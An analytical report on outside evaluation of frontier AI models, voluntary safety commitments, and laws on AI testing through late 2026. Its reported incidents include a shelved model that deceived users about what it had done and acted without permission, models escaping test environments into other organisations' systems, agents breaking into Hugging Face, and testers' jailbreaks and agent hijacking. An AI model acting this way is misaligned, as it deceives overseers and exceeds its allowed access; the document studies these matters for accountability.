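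Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also set conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,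 Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers have the same complaint. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that within three weeks, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against their users or whether safeguards would detect it.

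The programme is still far deeper than what METR and Apollo did on GPT-4o in 2024. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. This right protects readers even if Apollo's access turns out to be poor, because a report that lists what Apollo could not examine is harder to present as a clean result.

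### Whether dependence makes evaluators softer

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the company controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only invites it to test. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access to the next model, and an organisation that exists to test frontier models can't do much without access. This can affect how a report is worded even if nobody makes a threat. Kalkar and several of the co-authors work for AI evaluation organisations, so they may benefit from the larger system of independent evaluation they propose.

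In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) questions the independence of METR, the best-known evaluator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

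*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. These ties might lead an evaluator to exaggerate dangers, while dependence on a company might lead it to understate them, and there's no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

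Evaluators have responded partly by proposing minimum conditions for independent work, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). These cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Evaluators also disclose more about their constraints than the companies require. When OpenAI redacted one of METR's reports, METR told readers that the company's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone.

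The evaluators' published findings also suggest that they don't simply please the companies they test. METR exposed gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, the UK institute broke through OpenAI's safeguards, and Apollo publicly objected to the access it was given while its pilot was still running. But readers can see only the criticism that was published. Finding out whether dependence makes evaluators less critical would require comparing their private reports with the public ones, or comparing evaluators who need a company's goodwill with others who don't.

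Other critics object to the purpose of outside testing. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because companies may continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. Evaluators partly agree. UK AISI considers the science too immature to certify a system as safe, and METR said of its o3 tests that testing before release is not enough to manage the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on experts' opaque judgment when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. On that view, even a completely independent evaluator should publish its evidence as well as its verdict.

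Legislators have started to reduce the companies' control over outside testing. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California has created an official status for qualified evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that a separate fund assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. Evaluators would then no longer lose income for writing a harsh report, but they would still need a legal right to access the model.

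## What companies did when tests found danger

Outside testing protects people only if the company acts on the findings, even when testers have excellent access and complete freedom to publish. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text requires companies to respond to outside testers' reports. To learn whether companies respond, researchers have to compare testers' findings with companies' later announcements.

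### What followed 1,120 outside findings

The broadest comparison of this kind is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published it on 18 November 2026. The researchers collected evaluation reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They split the reports into separate findings, then narrowed these down.

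| Step | Number | Compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Of those, findings with no qualifying company response | 154 | 86% |

The researchers counted a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to the developers' own published frameworks. The last condition is fair to the companies because it uses their own standards for serious danger, but it leaves out any danger the frameworks don't cover.

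Only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%, had a company response that met a demanding standard. The response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and it had to be proportionate to the danger. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

An invented example shows how these rules sort findings. Suppose a group of biologists publishes a report on a company's new chatbot with four findings:

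- The chatbot refuses direct requests for help with a pathogen. This is a finding, but not an adverse one.
- Chatbots in general are overconfident about laboratory work. This is adverse, but it concerns no identifiable model, so nobody can trace a response to it.
- The chatbot sometimes reveals a minor detail that it should withhold. This is adverse and traceable, but it might not be serious enough to meet the criteria for significant risk.
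- One jailbreak gets the chatbot to give complete instructions for making the pathogen. This is adverse, traceable and significant.

If the company then announces a filter against the jailbreak and credits the biologists, it has responded in the required sense. If it only adds a warning message, the response is specific but hardly proportionate. If the jailbreak fails on its next model but the release notes mention only "improved safety", the finding is counted among the 154, even though the company may have fixed the problem completely.

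The researchers also documented what they call policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one of the 40 involved binding action, so when a company did not respond to a finding, a public authority very rarely forced it to. The policy percentages are based on 211 findings and the company percentages on 179, so they can't be added to get the share of dangers that somebody dealt with.

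### Why 86% is not a rate of neglect

The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is little public evidence of companies consistently responding to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. The data don't support the stronger claim that companies ignore 86% of the dangers outsiders find.

A company can fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps because it doesn't want to describe a new defence to the people trying to get around it, or because it already knew about the fault from its own tests. Many fixes also have no single cause. If five groups report similar jailbreaks and the company retrains its model to resist all of them, it may never link the retraining to any one report. The study would then count up to five findings as having no response, even though the company had solved the problem.

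Some findings may also be wrong. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities was about twice as high as the evidence supported. A company that finds a flaw in a test has no reason to change its model in response, though it could publish its reply. Companies also had less than three months to respond to a report from August 2026 before the study came out.

If companies had quietly fixed a third of the 154 findings counted as unaddressed, the share left unaddressed would fall from 86% to 57%. To bring it below half, they would have to have fixed at least 65. Quiet fixes on that scale are plausible for jailbreaks, which companies patch routinely, but less so for a model's general tendency to deceive, which is much harder to fix.

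The true rate of neglect could also be higher than 86%. A company that announces an ineffective fix would still be among the 25. The study also starts from published findings, and companies have some control over which findings outsiders publish. Charnock and colleagues warn about exit clauses in agreements with evaluators, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. A count of public reports would miss any finding that a company both ignored and kept secret.

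The figure is best read as a measure of accountability, like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments. It measures how often readers can check that a company dealt with a reported danger. Companies could improve it easily. Software makers routinely publish notices that name a flaw, give the version that fixes it and credit the person who found it. These notices usually don't help attackers much because they come out after the repair. An AI company could do the same for most jailbreaks. This would be harder for a finding with no clean repair, but the company could at least state what it had tried.

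A notice still wouldn't prove that the repair worked. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to document their fixes and the reasons for them, and to send that record to the evaluator and an oversight body. The evaluator would then test the model again, including for regressions, which are faults that appear or return when a developer changes something else. After comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the Belfer Center researchers also call for formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults, verifying the repairs and following up.

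### Faults that companies fixed after outside reports

Companies have documented some repairs in enough detail to link them to specific test findings. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the British and American government institutes had attacked successive versions of its safeguards, some before release. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic said it then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than only that jailbreak.

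OpenAI published a similar account the same month. The American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had initially thought its other protections made the flaws harmless, and that it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

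These cases count against the idea that outside testing is purely ceremonial. OpenAI's staff had misjudged a danger, outsiders proved them wrong, and the company changed the product. But the repairs cost little compared with giving up a release, and a company that sells an agent to businesses already has strong commercial reasons to stop strangers from taking it over. A harder test is how a company responds when acting on a result would mean losing customers, money or time.

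### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In one of Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, including stricter filters on dangerous requests and better security for the model's weights.

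Anthropic's written policy at the time required the company to treat a model as though it had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was still below it.

Anthropic had set the threshold in advance, and when the test result was ambiguous, it chose the more cautious interpretation. It also documented its work at length. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a 122-page system card for Opus 4 and a smaller model, with 36 pages on severe risks, and a separate 25-page report on the new safeguards. But only about two pages of the card covered outside evaluations, so readers had to trust Anthropic's own tests for most of the evidence.

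Anthropic had to build and run the filters, and filters of this kind inevitably block some legitimate scientists. But it still released the model to the public, and that same month it had narrowed its security standard to exclude more kinds of insider. The episode shows that a threshold can lead a company to add safeguards, but not that it could stop a company from releasing a product.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

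In April 2026, Anthropic went further and declined to put a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals would have valued the same skill. Anthropic therefore gave the model to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models became widely available.

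In this case the model had actually done something dangerous, which is more convincing evidence than a high score on a question-and-answer test. The decision also cost Anthropic more than the Opus 4 safeguards had, because the company gave up sales of its most capable model to most of its customers and promised participating organisations up to $100 million worth of free use.

Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its policy two months earlier, so no threshold required the restriction, and readers of the policy had no reason to expect it. The decision may also have helped Anthropic commercially. It drew attention to how powerful the model was, and a company short of computing power might limit access to a very large model anyway. The organisations that repaired their software still benefited from the protection, but these possible motives make the case weaker evidence that Anthropic would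 accept a similar loss when it had less to gain.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release because of safety concerns.

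Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its instructions. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as when it shipped a model to users, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

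This is the clearest case of a bad test result stopping a product. The company had a launch month and a more capable model, but it gave up the launch because of a specific result from its own tests. The newer model was less honest than the one it was meant to replace, which illustrates why Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to check for regressions.

Canceling the model was a smaller loss for OpenAI than it first appears. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the cancellation, so customers had new models to use. The cancellation delayed an improved flagship by only weeks, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

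No written pledge seems to have required the decision. Jain explained it by citing alignment tests and reliability, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework concern what a model can do.

Customers would also have noticed this fault. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a database and later finds that it deleted records and denied it will complain, and may sue. OpenAI also had reason to be careful after a summer in which, as Zeff recounts, AI systems across the industry had gone out of control. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict that a company would cancel an unreliable agent, since buyers can judge the result. The cancellation is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a pleasant, reliable model that gave too much help to someone making a pathogen, because almost no customer would ever find out.

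The White House commitments call for reports on models that a company releases, so a company can shelve a model without publishing anything about it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have held back other models that outsiders don't know about. If so, tests change decisions more often than the known cases suggest.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 came at an earlier stage, before the company had trained the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced several voluntary steps, including a delay in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed "a higher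 standard of alignment and security" than it then had, and postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic attributed the delay to a judgment rather than a test result. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. The company had declared earlier in November that it had met its own threshold for AI research, but Amodei did not present the delay as a consequence.

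People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

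The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. A company that starts training six weeks late may launch its product about six weeks late, which matters to customers and investors. But its researchers keep working and can use what they learn in the delayed run, so the underlying technology loses much less time. The delay therefore probably hurt Anthropic's business more than it slowed AI progress. Lifland expects a larger effect on AI progress from Anthropic's experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to that rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

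A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic may have just finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third points out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. An outsider can't settle this from an essay, but the METR team that now has employee-like access at Anthropic might be able to, for example by checking what the company had scheduled for November before it decided to wait.

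No written pledge required the delay. The current policy obliges Anthropic to hold back only in two situations defined by its competitors' progress, and Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. The delay fits that argument, so the stated reason for it looks less like an excuse invented afterwards for a technical hold-up.

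### How often a bad result changes a decision

The table leaves out restrictions that governments ordered, since those say little about what a company would do by choice.

| Decision | What the company cited | What it gave up | Required by a written pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that could no longer rule out serious help with biological weapons | The cost of filters and security; the release went ahead | Yes |
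| Restricted release of Claude Mythos, April 2026 | The model's discovery of thousands of serious software flaws | General sales of its most capable model | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and more unauthorised action than its predecessor | A planned October launch | Apparently not |
| Delay of Anthropic's next training run, November 2026 | A judgment that security and alignment needed to improve | At least six weeks | No |

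These decisions are consistent with the Belfer Center's result because they mostly concern a different kind of evidence. The Center studied how companies responded to outsiders' published findings up to August 2026. The four decisions rested mainly on companies' own tests and judgments, and two came after the study period. Companies may well take their own results more seriously, since their staff understand the tests and managers hear about problems before launch. They may also prefer not to credit outsiders. Either way, bad results are likely to change decisions more often when the company found the problem itself.

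The best available estimate is that companies responded visibly and proportionately to about one in seven significant findings from outsiders (25 of 179). The true rate is probably higher, because companies fix some problems without announcing it.

No comparable rate exists for companies' own tests, which make up about 350 of the evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced. Researchers could pick out the bad results from these and check what each company did next, much as the Belfer Center's researchers did for outside findings. But system cards cover models that companies released, so the count would miss any model a company abandoned.

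Without that count, the known cases support only a rough answer. Bad results sometimes change decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most often, the company adds safeguards and releases the model anyway, as happened with Opus 4 and again when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Both companies have also held models back at some disadvantage to themselves, but they do this much less often and not dependably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't. By contrast, in the best-documented case outside the leading group, xAI released Grok 4 although it exceeded the thresholds in the company's own draft framework.

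Written thresholds have so far had a narrower effect than the Seoul commitments suggest. They led to extra safeguards, but in the three cases where a company held back a model or a training run, it appears to have used its own discretion. These cases support the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will decide. Someone who had read every published framework in early 2026 could not have predicted that Anthropic would restrict Mythos or that OpenAI would cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and could not have cited a broken promise if both companies had released the models on schedule.

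## Whether the commitments caused the change

The leading AI companies test their models more thoroughly than they did in early 2023, but that doesn't show that their commitments caused the change. Showing that would require knowing how much the same companies would have tested without signing, which nobody can observe. The available evidence is indirect: what companies did before they signed, how signatories compare with other developers, and what else was pushing companies to test at the time.

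### Testing before the promises

In its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had begun bringing in outside experts in August 2022, almost a year before the White House commitments. More than 50 of them tested GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center worked with early versions and never had the final one, a weakness that some later outside tests have shared.

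The card covers weapons, cyberattacks, interaction with other systems, self-replication and bias. The red-teaming promise in the White House commitments listed the same five subjects four months later, so it largely described what OpenAI was already doing. The promise could have changed more at companies that had done little testing, but five of the sixteen signatories still scored zero on every testing indicator at the end of 2024.

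Wang and colleagues even gave companies credit for some work they had finished before signing. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event in August 2023, and all four signed on 12 September. Signing can't have led them to take part, but the White House backed the event and may have encouraged them to do both.

OpenAI's record after signing is mixed. More than 100 outsiders red-teamed GPT-4o in 2024, about twice as many as for GPT-4. But METR tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, whereas the same team had tested GPT-4 before its release.

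The commitments more plausibly led companies to write safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the idea was already in use. But only four frameworks existed in September 2024, and as many as eleven signatories had finished one by the Seoul deadline of February 2025. No law then in force required one. Some companies may have been preparing for upcoming European duties, but the timing fits the Seoul deadline better. This change in what companies wrote is the clearest effect of any of the commitments.

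### Signatories and other developers

The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed and companies that didn't. The overall grades are poorly suited to this comparison because the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit under "Information Sharing" for signing the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice. A signatory would therefore score slightly higher even if it tested nothing. The risk-assessment grades avoid this problem because they concern "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", although they still depend heavily on what companies disclose.

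| Company | Signed at the White House in 2023 | Signed at Seoul | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Yes, through Google | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | No | Yes | D- |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | F |
| Mistral | No | Yes | F |
| Alibaba | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

The two companies that did not sign at Seoul both got an F, and five of the seven signatories did better. But four of the nine companies got an F, so the chance that two companies picked at random would both have an F is 4/9 × 3/8, or one in six. Nationality explains the result equally well. Both non-signatories are Chinese, and Z.ai, the one Chinese company that signed, also got an F.

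The White House signatures match the grades much better, since the four companies that signed in 2023 have the four highest grades. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, so luck would produce this split less than 1% of the time. That doesn't mean signing improved testing. The White House approached large American developers that already led the field, and xAI had only just been founded. The same selection bias affected studies of environmental programmes. Also, anyone who looks for patterns in nine companies after seeing their grades is likely to find one.

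Following the same company over time removes some of these differences. Between the winter 2025 index and the July 2026 one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both had signed at Seoul long before, so a new signature cannot explain either move. The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing the behaviour of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

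Comparing systems of oversight instead of companies has the same problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements, ranging from American courts' use of sentencing software to the AI companies' voluntary commitments. The voluntary commitments have the weakest design of the six, but they also cover the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate the effect of a weak design from the difficulty of overseeing a very capable model.

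### Laws that now require some of the same things

Several laws have begun to require parts of what companies had promised, which makes it harder to attribute recent testing to the promises.

| Law or code | When it applies | What it requires on testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | New general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; older ones from 2 August 2027; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Evaluation of models that pose "systemic risk", including documented adversarial testing |
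| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Nothing on its own; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act, and promise outside evaluation with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Following a published safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments when a new model comes out, including how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
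| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year |

Of these, only the EU Act directly requires a developer to test its model. California's law lets a company choose its own tests and thresholds but requires it to follow its own framework, so it can be fined for breaking its promises. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's duties will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

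None of these laws can explain the testing of GPT-4, and they do little to explain the frameworks of early 2025. They are much more likely to explain what came later. In spring 2025, when only a voluntary promise called for a card, Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on time in September 2026, when California's law was in force. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that five leading companies published to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

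Legal duties may also have given companies a reason to promise less. Once California could penalise a developer for departing from its framework, every firm commitment in it became a potential liability. Anthropic removed its broad promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But the company gave other reasons, and Google DeepMind had loosened its framework before the law applied, so the law's influence on these changes is only a suspicion.

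### Lawsuits, customers and government orders

Companies also test because failures are expensive. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Business customers that give an agent access to their accounts also want to know that it won't delete them.

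These pressures work best for visible, traceable harm, so they encourage tests for runaway agents much more than tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The Hugging Face incident also suggests that signing a commitment may have little effect on how a company acts internally. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before the break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives wanted faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. By then, OpenAI had been a signatory for about three years. The break-in set off the safety push of autumn 2026, so it is a more plausible cause of the new promises made that season than anything the companies had signed before.

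The American government gave companies another reason to cooperate when it started restricting model releases. The sequence began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* reports that in May the government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

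Then, in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the government had never used export controls in this way.

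In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for testing the most capable models but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review before a model's release, during which the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit use even by the company's own staff. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit theirs and feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. A coalition asked for the text in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules.

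After June, a company that submitted a model for "voluntary" testing knew that the government could take the product off the market. Its cooperation is therefore poor evidence that it would keep a promise without that threat. The same caution applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct since the summer, including the unusually deep outside access that both have offered. They might have offered this access without outside pressure, but by then they faced incidents, lawsuits, pending bills and a government willing to block releases, so it is impossible to say how much the promises of 2023 and 2024 contributed.

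### Promises as a model for law

Defenders can reply that the commitments' main effect was on legislation rather than on signatories' testing. No company had published a safety framework before September 2023. Companies invented the practice, the Seoul commitments made it an international expectation, and legislators turned it into law. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. On this account, the commitments could have mattered a great deal even if most signatories had ignored them.

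The resemblance between the texts supports this. California requires thresholds, safeguards and a description of outsiders' role in assessing risk, all of which appear in the Seoul text. The Center for American Progress describes the models covered by the August framework as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which is nearly the Seoul definition. Legislators would also have found it harder to require a kind of document that nobody had written, and a company that already published one had less reason to oppose the requirement.

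Anthropic and METR had developed the idea of a framework before any government asked for one, so lawmakers might have copied it even without the Seoul commitments. They also copied its weaknesses. California allows each developer to choose its own thresholds, much as American civil-rights law came to accept equal-opportunity offices that employers had designed themselves. A law can therefore make a company keep its promises even when those promises are inadequate.

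The commitments may also have delayed stronger rules, an effect Westphal and Zajac found when companies adopted incentive plans but did not use them. There is some sign of this at the federal level, where Duball describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a stopgap for legislation that President Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. But Congress had failed to agree on AI rules for years, so the accord may have filled a gap that would have existed anyway. In the states, where the laws came after the promises, the commitments seem to have mattered more as a model for legislation than as a cause of delay.

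*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and that OpenAI supports the bill. If it passes, this newer practice will become another voluntary experiment turned into a legal duty. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines a "critical safety incident" to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

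### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest White House commitments go by two names. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Duball call them the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which is the better choice for an official name. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term on 29 September, the day of the signing, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

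Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page text. It calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep the model from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed;
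- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The passage on hacking followed embarrassing disclosures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

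Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it to reporters as a start, and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

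*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed on in early December with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The list has no date for the auditor to finish an audit.

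Wang and colleagues wanted future commitments to be precise, fitted to each company and open to public verification. The accord is more precise than the earlier promises in one respect, because it sets a deadline of 31 December. Anyone can tell on 1 January whether a company has met it, provided the company names its auditor. The duties themselves are vaguer, since controls must work "as intended" and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Four of the six companies have had safety teams for years, and Anthropic and OpenAI already work with METR, so they could probably meet many of the December requirements without changing anything.

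The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which gave OpenAI and Adobe nearly identical duties. But it still treats Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, like the companies whose models are the main concern, and it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets. Its list of dangers is also shorter, with no mention of self-replication or radiological weapons in the reported wording. That wording also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop if no safeguard is enough.

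Verification is the weakest part. The reported wording does not require a company to publish its auditor's findings, and the auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the problem is real. When the Future of Life Institute asked about independent testers, Meta's list included a company in which Meta owned a 49% stake.

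### What a real compliance review would need

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), an older proposal by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, is a useful standard for judging the audit clause. It recommends that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework, while accepting that such reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. It also sets out six practical questions that any review has to answer, and the accord leaves most of them open.

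| Question | Answer under the accord and its deadlines |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| What information can the reviewer use? | Not specified |
| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | By whether controls work "as intended"; the company's own standards are due by 31 January |
| What does the public learn? | No stated duty to publish |
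| What happens after a bad finding? | The board committee makes sure that the company fixes the problem; no stated duty to hold back a model |
| When does the review take place? | Hiring by 31 December; no date for completion |

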